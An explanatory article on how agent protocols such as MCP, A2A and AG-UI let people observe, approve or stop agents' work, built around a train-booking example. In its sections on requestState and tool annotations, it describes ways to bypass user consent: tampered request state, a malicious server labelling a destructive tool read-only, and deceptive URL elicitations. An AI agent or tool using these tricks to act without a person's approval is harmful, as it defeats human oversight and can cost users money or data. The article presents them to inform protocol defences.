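# Human-in-the-loop primitives in agent interoperability protocols

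## What is a human-in-the-loop primitive, and how can one be judged?

Agent interoperability protocols are shared message formats that let AI agents, software tools and applications from different companies work together. An agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing each action as it goes. A tool is something, such as a calendar, database or payment service, that the agent can use to look up information or carry out a task. A protocol specifies which messages the programs may exchange, what each message contains and how the receiver must respond, so engineers at different companies can build compatible products without coordinating directly.

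Most traffic over these protocols is between machines, but a small part concerns a person. A human-in-the-loop primitive is a message, state or field in a protocol whose stated purpose is to let a person see, answer, approve, stop or redirect an agent's work. "Primitive" is a programmer's word for a basic building block. The protocol supplies only the primitive, and designers build the confirmation window or stop button on top of it. The definition relies on stated purpose because nothing in a message guarantees that a person will read it.

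### A train ticket and four companies

Suppose someone asks the assistant app on their phone to book a train to a wedding on Saturday for under £60. The assistant checks the calendar, then hands the booking to a travel company's agent. That agent calls a rail operator's ticketing tool and finds only one fare within the budget, and it is non-refundable. Only the person who made the request can decide whether that is acceptable, but they are two companies away from the program that needs the answer.

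An agent chain is a series of agents and tools, often from different vendors, in which each passes work to the next. It contains three kinds of link, each with its own protocol.

An agent connects to a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for the user to carry out, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user runs, here the assistant app. The client is the part of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with the server. The server is the program that offers tools, here the calendar company's.

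The link between agents uses A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the protocol assumes the other agent is opaque. The assistant receives a public description of the travel agent (an "agent card"), an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through, but does not learn the travel agent's tools, model or plans.

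AG-UI, the Agent-User Interaction Protocol, connects an agent to its user by streaming the agent's events, such as text, tool calls and progress, to the application the user sees. The narrower Agent Client Protocol does a similar job between code editors and coding agents.

"Client" means different things in MCP and A2A, which causes much confusion. In MCP, it is a component inside the user's application. In A2A, it is the program that handed over the task, so the travel agent's client is the assistant, not the traveller. The term "host" also fits the travel agent poorly. The agent acts as an MCP host when it calls the rail operator's server, but it runs in a data centre with no user running it, and its closest equivalent to a user is another company's software.

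### How the protocols arose and who governs them

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The first stable specification, A2A 1.0, followed on 12 March 2026. AG-UI began as internal software at CopilotKit, which makes tools for putting agents into applications, according to the company's *AG-UI Is Redefining the Agent–User Interaction Layer*. CopilotKit opened the protocol to others in 2025 and released AG-UI 1.0, with a stable specification, on 30 September 2026, according to its *Introducing AG-UI 1.0*.

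MCP changed most in the version dated 2026-07-28. The project's release post describes a move to a "stateless" design, in which every request carries all the information needed to handle it and any copy of a server can answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This changed how a server asks the user a question, which MCP calls an elicitation. Earlier versions let the server send the question over a connection that both sides held open. In the new version, the server returns its questions as a result, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. The same release moved support for long-running work from the core protocol to an optional Tasks extension.

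The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, now hosts two of the three protocols, MCP and (since 17 August 2026) A2A. The foundation started in December 2025 with fewer than 40 members, AlgeriaTech reports, and had 247 by mid-August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). AG-UI, the protocol closest to the person, was not on the foundation's *Projects* list in late October. It has stayed with a single company, CopilotKit, which develops it in collaboration with the makers of agent frameworks and also offers its own AG-UI client.

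The Agentic AI Foundation's description of its own "stack" has the same gap. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists five layers: instructions for agents, the environment an agent runs in, connections to tools, traffic control, and connections between agents. None of them connects an agent to its user. The post also praises A2A because agents can delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". This is a reasonable goal, and there is a commercial motive for it. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), businesses would like to mix agents and tools from different providers without building a custom connection for every pair. But it means the primitives meant for people are part of designs whose main selling point is that people need not be involved.

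Version numbers matter more here than for most software, because two products can both advertise support for a protocol but implement different versions, and so handle the same question to the user differently. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. An A2A request that names no version counts as version 0.3, not the latest. Features deprecated in MCP 2026-07-28 will keep working for at least twelve months.

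### What a specification can oblige anyone to do

Specification writers put certain words in capitals, following an internet convention called BCP 14. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something an implementer does unless there is a good reason not to, and MAY marks something optional.

Under the pre-release draft of AG-UI 1.0, software conforms if it satisfies every MUST that applies to it, and departing from a SHOULD is "a decision that needs a reason, not a violation". An application MUST NOT represent an action as approved by the user when it was not. It SHOULD obtain the user's explicit consent before it runs a tool call with side effects, so an application that never asks can still conform if it has a reason.

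Even the MUST has limits, since the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, according to the draft. A SHOULD also becomes weaker in a chain, because the traveller benefits only if every company between the phone and the ticket follows it, and each may have a good reason not to.

### Observability and directability

Judging whether primitives help a person takes more than listing them. The ideas for doing so predate language models and come from research on aircraft cockpits, army exercises and robots.

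In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to blaming "human error" whenever people and machines together perform badly. They argued that many such systems work only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines. They wanted designers to build in two characteristics from the beginning. Observability means that users can follow what the automated agents are doing, what they will do next, and how this relates to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect the machines fluently when they recognize a need to intervene, which requires more than being able to shut them off.

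Two years later, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Woods, Klein, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) started from what people need to work together. Participants have to agree, often tacitly, to cooperate (the "Basic Compact"), be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning their shared relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines.

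Their cases come largely from aviation. Highly automated flight management systems often left airline pilots baffled about what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation could also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice on a wing made the lift uneven, the system corrected for it without alerting the crew until it neared the limit of what it could correct. The crew then took over too late, or unprepared. Klein and colleagues thought the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, was a poor one because in practice the alarm goes off either too early and too often, or too late.

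Common ground also takes effort to maintain, which they illustrated with an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a display that the whole staff shared, but the brigade commander still telephoned a subordinate because the technology didn't show whether that person had noticed it. Phrases such as "roger that" provide this confirmation. When a system only sends messages, people have to check for themselves that the messages were received.

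Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these principles into a design method for robots. They separated out three properties:

- Observability is making the pertinent aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others.
- Predictability is acting predictably enough that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they plan their own.
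- Directability is the ability to direct others' behaviour and to be directed by them. It covers commands, but also suggestions, and warnings that may lead the other party to change course.

Johnson and colleagues built on an earlier system by Fong, in which a robot asked a human operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. In most of the primitives in today's protocols, a machine likewise pauses and a person answers. Johnson and colleagues thought this approach too narrow, because it limited the person to making up for the robot's deficiencies. Much good teamwork is unsolicited, as when people mention that they are running late or that it has started to rain.

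For agent chains, two properties are simpler to work with than three. Observability is how well a person can tell what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how much a person can change what an agent is doing, including by stopping it. This treats predictability as part of observability, as Christoffersen and Woods did. Separating them is useful for robots, because an operator can see a robot clearly and still not be able to predict where it will step. But a person following agents on a phone sees only what the agents disclose, so they depend on the same messages to know what the agents are doing and what they will do next.

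Some of this research is out of date. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that few agents read their operators' signals with any real understanding, but current language models interpret casual remarks quite well. Operators still have difficulty predicting what agents will do. Klein and colleagues observed that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable, and today's agents are far more adaptable than the ones they were considering.

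A harder problem is that their people and machines mostly belonged to one crew, brigade or laboratory, where a designer could decide what everyone saw. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to make their targets, states, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to their supervisors. A2A 1.0 instead assumes that another company's agent hides its internals and reports a status. This helps vendors protect trade secrets, among other things, and neither side has to understand how the other's agent works. Johnson and colleagues said designers should aim for *sufficient* observability and directability, not the maximum, and warned that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The traveller does not need the travel agent's prompts or search history. Whether a card, an identifier and a state are sufficient depends on what the person has to be able to do.

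### Five tests

Five questions cover most of what that person must be able to do. Each applies to a single primitive or a whole chain.

1. **Can the person tell who is asking, and why?** The phone shows "Accept a non-refundable fare?" The traveller should be able to tell whether the question comes from the assistant, the travel company or the rail operator, and what prompted it. Those parties have different interests in the answer. This is the pilots' "why is it doing that?", with the extra difficulty that "it" may be any of several companies.

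2. **Can the person see the state of the work?** At a minimum that means whether the task is running, waiting, finished or failed. Preferably it also covers what comes next and whether an agent is struggling. A travel agent that has quietly failed to get a seat five times and is still trying is in the position of the autopilot with ice on its wing.

3. **Can the person stop it?** A stop button on the phone certainly reaches the assistant. It may not reach the ticketing tool two links away, and that is where the money gets spent.

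4. **Can the person redirect it unasked?** The wedding moves to Sunday while the travel agent is still searching, and no question is pending. Either a correction can reach the agent at work, or the traveller has to cancel and begin again. Fong's robot, as described, would fail this test: its operator could answer questions but had no way to volunteer anything.

5. **Can the person learn whether the answer took effect?** The traveller taps "decline". That the phone registered the tap says little about whether the rail operator released the seat or charged the card. The brigade commander had to make a telephone call to settle a question of this kind.

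The first two tests concern observability, and the next two concern directability. The fifth concerns common ground. Designers can easily overlook it because an answer lost along the chain looks the same on the user's screen as one that worked.

A specification can fall short on any of these tests by having no message for the purpose, by making the message optional, or by requiring it on one link when the next link has no place for the information. The last case is the easiest to miss when reading one protocol at a time. For example, if the rail operator's server states clearly why it is asking, but the travel agent passes on only that input is needed, the ticketing link passes the first test and the traveller still cannot tell who is asking.

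An assistant can pass all five and still demand too much of the person using it. The last of the ten challenges is to limit the time and energy that coordination takes from everyone involved. An assistant that relayed every event from every agent to the traveller's phone, and asked for approval at each step, would score well, but the traveller would soon stop reading the messages and tap "accept" every time.

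## How does a tool server ask the user a question?

The only fare the rail operator's server found within the budget is non-refundable, so the server has to check whether the user will accept it. It sends the question as an elicitation, which the client delivers to the user. This is easiest to follow if the assistant on the traveller's phone calls the server directly, with no travel agent in between.

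Under MCP 2026-07-28, the server cannot initiate contact with the phone, so it must put the question in its reply to a call from the client. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* defines the exchange that follows.

### One confirmation, message by message

The client starts by calling the tool. These messages omit the metadata in every request, which lists the protocol version and the client's capabilities, including whether the client can ask a user questions.

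```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_ticket",
    "arguments": { "day": "Saturday", "max_price": 60 }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the fares and replies with a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "fare_terms": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
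        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "The only fare under £60 costs £54 and is non-refundable.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "book_it": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Book this fare" }
            },
            "required": ["book_it"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...9fA"
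  }
}
```

The value `input_required` means that the tool's work is unfinished; an ordinary result has the value `complete` instead. `inputRequests` is a map that holds each question under a key chosen by the server (`fare_terms`). `requestState` holds data for the server's own later use. The client must return it unchanged and must not try to read it, so the server does not need to store anything after the first call ends.

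The app shows the question, and the traveller ticks the box and taps "Submit". The client then repeats the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_ticket",
    "arguments": { "day": "Saturday", "max_price": 60 },
    "inputResponses": {
      "fare_terms": { "action": "accept", "content": { "book_it": true } }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qx...9fA"
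  }
}
```

The tool and arguments are the same, but the `id` is new, because the protocol treats the two calls as independent. Any copy of the operator's server can handle the second call. It checks the state, finds the answer under the key, books the seat and returns a `complete` result.

The user has agreed only if the action is `accept` and the field is `true`. A traveller who taps "Submit" without ticking the box sends `accept` with `false`, and a server that checked only the action would sell them the ticket. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) uses a form with the same structure to confirm the deletion of three files, where this mistake would be worse.

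One reply can contain several questions. The map can also hold requests that no person needs to see, such as one to run a prompt through the client's AI model, though MCP 2026-07-28 deprecates that feature. If the server needs more information after the first answers, it can ask again. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the pattern, gives the example of a tool that marks a software bug as resolved. The organisation's rules require certain fields to be filled in first, so the server asks for them over several rounds and collects the answers in `requestState`.

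The protocol does not limit the number of rounds. Körbächer tells server developers to count them and refuse to continue past a sensible number. On the client side, the official Python SDK stops after ten rounds by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*.

### What a form can ask

The question about the fare uses form mode, in which the server describes some fields and the client draws them. Under MCP 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* allows only a flat form, meaning a single level of named fields, and each field must have one of a few simple types:

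- text, optionally with length limits or a required format (email address, web address, date, or date and time)
- a number, optionally with a minimum and maximum
- yes or no
- a choice of one or several items from a list

The restrictions make forms easy for any client to display, but they rule out questions with more structure. The rail operator cannot ask for a list of passengers, each with a name and a date of birth, so it has to number the fields ("passenger 1 name", "passenger 2 name") or ask in several rounds. It cannot show the railcard field only to travellers who have a railcard. To let travellers compare three fares by price, time and refund terms, it has to put the details in the message or the list labels.

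Any field can have a default value, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill it in. This saves typing, but the server chooses the default, and the elicitation rules do not restrict its choice. If the rail operator set "Book this fare" to yes by default, a traveller who tapped "Submit" without reading would buy the ticket. Clients MUST let users review and change their answers before sending them, but this helps only if the user notices that the box is already ticked.

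Servers MUST NOT use forms to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Names and email addresses are allowed.

### Accept, decline and cancel

The client returns one of three actions. "Accept" means the user approved and submitted the request. "Decline" means the user explicitly refused, for example by clicking "Reject". "Cancel" means the user dismissed the question without choosing, for example by closing the window or pressing Escape, or that the browser failed to load.

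A decline means the user decided against the request, while a cancel means they made no decision. After a decline, the specification suggests that the server offer alternatives, such as a later train with a refundable fare. After a cancel, the server can ask again another time. Treating a cancel as a refusal would lose customers who closed a window by accident, and treating a decline as a dismissal would pester people who had already said no. Unlike a cancel, a decline is also evidence that somebody saw the question.

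None of the three actions lets the traveller change the subject. The traveller can reply "No, but try Sunday" only if the server included a text field for it, so elicitation on its own has the same limitation as Fong's robot. Depending on the app, the traveller may be able to type it to the assistant instead, which can then make a new call.

### Sending the user to a web page

Because forms may not ask for payment details, the rail operator uses URL mode to take a card number. The server sends a web address and a message, the client asks the traveller for permission to open the page, and the traveller types the card number into the operator's site in a browser. The client has no access to what the traveller enters there, so the card number stays out of the assistant, the AI model's context and any servers in between.

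*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed URL mode because servers otherwise had to use workarounds, such as requesting API keys through ordinary forms. If payments went through the client (the user's own app), its makers would also have to meet the card industry's security standards, which few want to do. URL mode therefore deliberately hides the most sensitive part of the transaction from the client.

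URL mode also changes the meaning of "accept", which now means only that the user has agreed to open a page. The user may then pay, abandon the payment or get stuck at the bank's security check, and the client is not notified directly of any of these outcomes. Under MCP 2026-07-28, the client repeats the original call, and the server checks whether the payment went through and returns either the ticket or another `input_required` result. Clients SHOULD offer buttons to retry or cancel in the meantime. An app that displayed "Booked" as soon as the traveller tapped "accept" would be wrong, and the test of whether an answer took effect is meant to catch this error.

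Because a server could send the user to a harmful web page, the client MUST show the full address and get explicit consent before opening the page, and MUST NOT fetch it beforehand. The client MUST also open the page in a way that prevents the app and the model from inspecting what the user types. On an iPhone, for example, Apple's SFSafariViewController meets this requirement, but its WKWebView does not. The client SHOULD also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use lookalike characters.

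The server has to check that the person who opens the page is the one who made the request. The specification describes an attack in which Alice asks a legitimate server to connect to an outside account, then sends the link to Bob, who uses the same server. Bob approves, thinking the connection is for his own use, and the server stores access to Bob's outside account under Alice's name. The server can prevent this by comparing the login in the browser with the login behind the original request.

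### What the user sees about the question

In both modes, clients MUST make clear which server is asking and provide clear options to decline and cancel. Every elicitation MUST include a message explaining why the interaction is needed, and clients SHOULD make clear what information the server wants and why. The specification does not prescribe a design, so a pop-up window and a line in a chat can both conform.

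A direct call from the phone to the rail operator mostly passes the test of who is asking and why. The identity is more reliable than the reason, because the server writes the reason itself. A rail operator with seats to fill could describe a non-refundable ticket as "our best-value fare", and the client couldn't check the terms independently.

### What the server has to protect

The client holds `requestState` between the two calls, and Körbächer describes how a dishonest client could abuse it. Suppose the state records that the server is at step one of deleting three files and still needs confirmation. The client could change "step one" to "step two", replace the three files with a system file, and send the state back. An unprotected server would then delete the system file as though the user had approved it.

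MCP 2026-07-28 therefore tells servers to treat `requestState` as attacker-controlled. If the state affects permissions, access to data or what the server does next, the protocol requires a cryptographic seal that reveals any change, and servers MUST reject a state whose seal fails. Servers SHOULD also include the user's identity, a fingerprint of the original request and a short expiry time under the seal. Then one traveller's state will not work for another, and a state issued for a £60 budget will not work on a call that raises the budget to £600. These measures do not stop the same client from using a valid state twice, so the server has to prevent that separately where it matters.

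The published pattern has a weaker rule on identity than the accepted proposal. Roth and McCaffrey wrote that servers MUST bind any user-specific data in the state to that user, but the published pattern lists the user's identity under SHOULD. On the separate elicitation page, servers still MUST bind each elicitation to the client and the user, so a careful developer would bind the data anyway.

A developer who worked from the project's own preview might not have sealed `requestState`. In the sample in Model Context Protocol's May 2026 release-candidate post, `requestState` is an unsealed base64 string, which anyone can decode to a step number and three file names. The sample also names the result type `inputRequired` and the field for the form `schema`, where the final version uses `input_required` and `requestedSchema`.

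The official Python kit now seals the state automatically in its standard server class, and each round expires after 600 seconds by default. But the client cannot see this deadline, because it must not look inside `requestState` and the result has no separate expiry field. The app therefore cannot tell the traveller to answer by 14:20, for example. If the traveller taps "accept" after eleven minutes, the server returns the error "Invalid or expired requestState", and the client has to start again. The kit returns the same error if the state was tampered with or if a server using the default settings restarted in the meantime, so the app cannot tell the traveller what went wrong.

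A short expiry makes sense because the fare may no longer be available. But Roth and McCaffrey had argued against the older design partly because a person might take days or months to answer, or never answer. State held by the client could wait that long without using server resources. A ten-minute default gives up much of this benefit, though developers can set a longer limit. A deadline that the client could read would be a small addition to the protocol and would let the app warn the user.

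When the Python kit generates a question from a tool's declared inputs, it ties the answer to the exact wording the user saw. If the wording changes, the server asks again, so approval of a £54 fare cannot become approval of a £59 one. But a message containing a live price may change every time the server builds it. Each answer then looks out of date, and the server keeps asking until the client gives up. The kit's documentation advises developers to build messages from the tool's arguments, which is awkward for ticket sellers because their customers mostly want to know the live price.

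### How the design changed

Elicitation first appeared in MCP 2025-06-18, which supported only forms. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) warned that the design might change in later versions. MCP 2025-11-25 added URL mode and lists from which the user can pick several items, according to the changelog by Model Context Protocol (2025). In both versions, the server sent its question over an open connection while the original call waited.

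This worked well when the server was a single program. But large services run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among them. Roth and McCaffrey explain that when copy A asks a question, the answer arrives as a new request, which the load balancer may send to copy B. Copy B has no record of the question, so either the copies need a shared database or the load balancer has to route the answer back to copy A. Copy A also has to stay in memory until the person replies. This is a lot of infrastructure for something like a weather tool to ask one question. Roth and McCaffrey reported that adoption of elicitation and similar features was "very low or blocked" for many remote servers. Their proposal, SEP-2322, replaced questions sent by the server with the repeated call.

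Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* (SEP-2260), a companion proposal, requires a server's questions to relate to something the client has requested. Earlier versions of the protocol only recommended this. The proposal gives two reasons that concern the user: people can understand that a question results from an action they started, and the client has some context for judging whether to provide the information. A GitHub search found only one program that broke the new rule, a contrived example by the proposal's author, so the change disrupted little.

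According to the release-candidate post, "a user is never prompted out of nowhere", though the user's agent may have started the action that led to the prompt. The rule makes the question traceable to that action, but a traveller who asked for a train ticket may still be surprised by a question from a seat-reservation tool that the assistant decided to call.

The main gain is that more servers can ask the user questions. Supabase, which hosts databases, runs its MCP server without stored sessions and had found elicitation hard to support. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase says in Model Context Protocol's release announcement that the company's tools can now confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Also, if one copy of a server fails before the user answers, another can take over, provided it has the right keys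 and data.

The losses are smaller but affect both directability and the user's knowledge of what happened:

- **No completion notice.** In MCP 2025-11-25, a server could tell the client that the user had finished on the web page, though delivery was not guaranteed. Model Context Protocol removed this message in 2026-07-28, so the client has to repeat the call to find out. The Agent Client Protocol stabilised the same two modes four days earlier and kept an optional completion notice, according to Agent Client Protocol (2026).
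- **No unprompted questions.** If the rail operator cancels the Saturday train on Friday night, its server has no open call to answer and so cannot ask whether the 10:40 would do. It has to wait for the assistant to call again.
- **No certainty of a reply.** Servers MUST NOT assume that the client will come back. If the phone goes into a bag and the client never repeats the call, the server cannot tell a traveller who is thinking from one who has gone.
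- **Harder programming.** A tool could previously pause in the middle, wait for the answer and continue. Now it has to stop and start again from the top, which Roth and McCaffrey admit is "less appealing". Work done before the question may also run twice unless the developer prevents it.

### Which clients can ask?

Elicitation is optional for clients. Under MCP 2026-07-28, a client declares on every request whether it supports forms, web pages or both, and servers MUST NOT send a kind of question the client has not declared.

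The clearest evidence of support comes from coding tools. *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, compared five vendors' documentation on 26 October 2026. Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code documented support for elicitation. The pages for Zed and Gemini CLI did not mention it, though these tools may still support it. Only Claude Code's page named the 2026-07-28 version. The guide also connected Claude Code 2.1.292 to a test server, and the client declared support for both forms and web pages. But according to its documentation, Claude Code handles these requests only in interactive terminal sessions, so a server cannot reach the user this way when Claude Code runs unattended.

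Support seems less common elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, labels each application with the features it supports. Of the first 16 in alphabetical order, only the desktop chat app AIQL TUUI had the elicitation label in May 2026. Such lists go out of date quickly, so some of the others may now support elicitation.

The new version also takes time to reach consumer apps. On release day, Anthropic said in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that support was rolling out across its products. In August, a compatibility table by Zuplo still listed the connectors in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps under the older connection method. Those apps may still support elicitation, which the older versions also had, but a server written only for the new pattern could not use it there. So a tool server's question is more likely to reach a programmer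 at a keyboard than a traveller with a phone.

If a server needs an answer from the user but the client doesn't support elicitation, the server can return an error that names the missing capability. Körbächer recommends refusing this way for destructive operations. The alternatives are to leave the call hanging or to proceed without asking.

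## How does an application decide which tool calls need the user's consent?

A server that runs a tool when it cannot ask the user may be relying on the host application to have asked already. Every tool call passes through the host, which can hold it back. In the train example, the assistant might show "Let the rail operator's `book_ticket` tool run, for Saturday, up to £60?" and send the call only after the traveller agrees.

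The host prompts the user before the tool call, when it has only the tool's description and the arguments the model supplied. The server has not looked up the fares yet, so the prompt cannot mention that the ticket is non-refundable. The server's elicitation comes during the call, after the lookup, so it can include this. But the server sends an elicitation only if its developer wrote one, whereas the host can stop any tool call, even if the tool's developer never thought about consent.

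MCP 2026-07-28 recommends, but does not require, that the host ask for the user's consent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), applications SHOULD keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". They SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can use and when it uses one. Clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so the user can notice private data before it reaches a stranger's server. Clients SHOULD also ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations", but the specification lets each host decide which operations are sensitive.

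### Four hints and a consent rule

To help with that decision, a server can attach tool annotations, which are optional hints about a tool's behaviour. MCP has had them since version 2025-03-26. A March 2026 post by the maintainers of Model Context Protocol gives four yes-or-no hints, with the value a host should assume when the server omits one:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a host might do if true |
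|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

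A calendar company's server might describe three of its tools like this, with the other fields left out:

```json
[
  { "name": "list_events",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true } },
  { "name": "add_event",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false } },
  { "name": "tidy_calendar" }
]
```

Suppose the assistant trusts this server and has this rule: run read-only tools at once, ask the user before running anything else, and add a warning if the tool may be destructive.

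- `list_events` runs without a prompt.
- `add_event` changes the calendar, so the assistant asks. There is no warning, because the tool only adds an entry.
- `tidy_calendar` has no annotations, so the defaults apply and the assistant asks with a warning. The tool may merge duplicate entries or delete last year's, and the host cannot tell which.

Under a looser rule, the assistant would ask only before calling destructive tools, so `add_event` would run without the user's consent. That is acceptable for a private reminder but less so for an entry that emails an invitation to forty wedding guests.

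Buying the train ticket shows a bigger gap, because none of the four hints is about money. The maintainers contrast destructive changes with additive ones, and a booking adds something. A rail operator could therefore label `book_ticket` non-destructive in good faith, although it spends £54 that the traveller cannot get back. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* has a broader test that would cover the purchase, which is whether the outcome is irreversible or difficult to reverse.

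Developers also disagree about `openWorldHint`. OpenAI lets developers set it to false for a tool limited to a private account, even if another company hosts the account. Outreach, which makes sales software, sets it to true on all its tools because they reach Outreach's own backend, according to the company's *Tool Annotations*. The calendar company could label `list_events` either way, depending on whose guidance it followed.

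### What is an unverified label worth?

The server's developer writes the annotations, and the protocol cannot check them. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

According to the March post, reviewers of the original proposal questioned whether clients could rely on annotations from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

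The maintainers accept most of the objection. They write that annotations enforce nothing, and that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. But they reply that annotations are still useful as one input to a policy. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the annotations, so it can block tools marked as destructive until somebody approves them. A host can also combine annotations with other information, such as whether the session has already touched private data.

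A host needs to trust the server only when a label would remove a consent prompt, because a dishonest server gains by labelling a dangerous tool safe. Such a server has little to gain by labelling a safe tool dangerous, so a host can act on `destructiveHint: true` from any server. Missing labels are also safe if the host applies the defaults, though they can cause unnecessary prompts.

Most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust, according to the March post, and Anthropic tells Claude Code users to verify that they trust a server before connecting it. But servers change after people install them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of those with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. Many of these changes, such as adding a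 tool, may be harmless. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not alert installed clients to this.

### How ChatGPT, Codex, VS Code and Claude use the hints

ChatGPT's developer mode, meant for people who build and test MCP connections, comes closest to the simple rule above. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it respects `readOnlyHint`, treats any tool without it as a write action, and asks for confirmation of write actions by default. It doesn't always work as documented. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, users complained that ChatGPT gave their read-only tools a "write" badge and asked about every call, though this is safer than failing to ask about a write action.

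Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In July 2026 OpenAI added a "writes" mode, which runs read-only tools without asking and requests approval for all others, including unannotated ones (Daniel Vaughan, *The Writes Mode*, 2026). Vaughan lists unannotated tools as running without a prompt in the older "auto" mode, but Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code and found that Codex's command-line version asks about them by default. The two accounts may describe different versions of Codex.

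VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is moving away from a fixed link between a tool's hints and approval prompts. *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server developers not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval, because approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and earlier approvals. Only the older "Local" way of running agents, due for removal in February 2027, uses `readOnlyHint` to decide whether to prompt the user before a call. It also uses `openWorldHint` to decide whether to ask the user about a tool's results.

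Before listing a connector in its public directory for Claude, Anthropic requires every tool to have a title and the applicable hint, although the protocol makes annotations optional. Claude can then run read-only tools without asking each time and require confirmation for destructive ones, subject to the user's and organisation's settings. Anthropic also rejects catch-all tools that can both read and write, since no single label would fit both uses. Missing annotations are the most common reason for rejection, at 30%, according to Anthropic's help pages.

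### How many tools have labels, and are they right?

Outside curated directories, about half of tools have no annotations when the largest publisher is excluded. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tried every remote server in the official registry on 27 July 2026, requesting lists of tools without calling any. They received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, and 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint. But a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hint fields for each. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to 52.8%. Of all the tools, 3.1% declared an actual destructive operation.

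In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own computer from the registry's packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords, and only 195 worked. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Of the 195 servers, 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one had no tools. A host that follows the defaults will therefore ask the user before every tool call on most of these servers, even for harmless lookups.

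Accuracy is harder to measure, because somebody has to work out what each tool does. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used a program to flag tools that might be destructive. Two AI models then read the code behind 366 of these tools, a third settled disagreements, and two people checked 60 of the labels. The researchers counted 269 tools as destructive, meaning that they could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

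Yao and colleagues estimate that if every host asked before running any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, 5.4% of the pairings between a host and one of these destructive tools would still involve no approval. In those pairings, the tool has one of the two labels and its server doesn't ask either. Including destructive tools that the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

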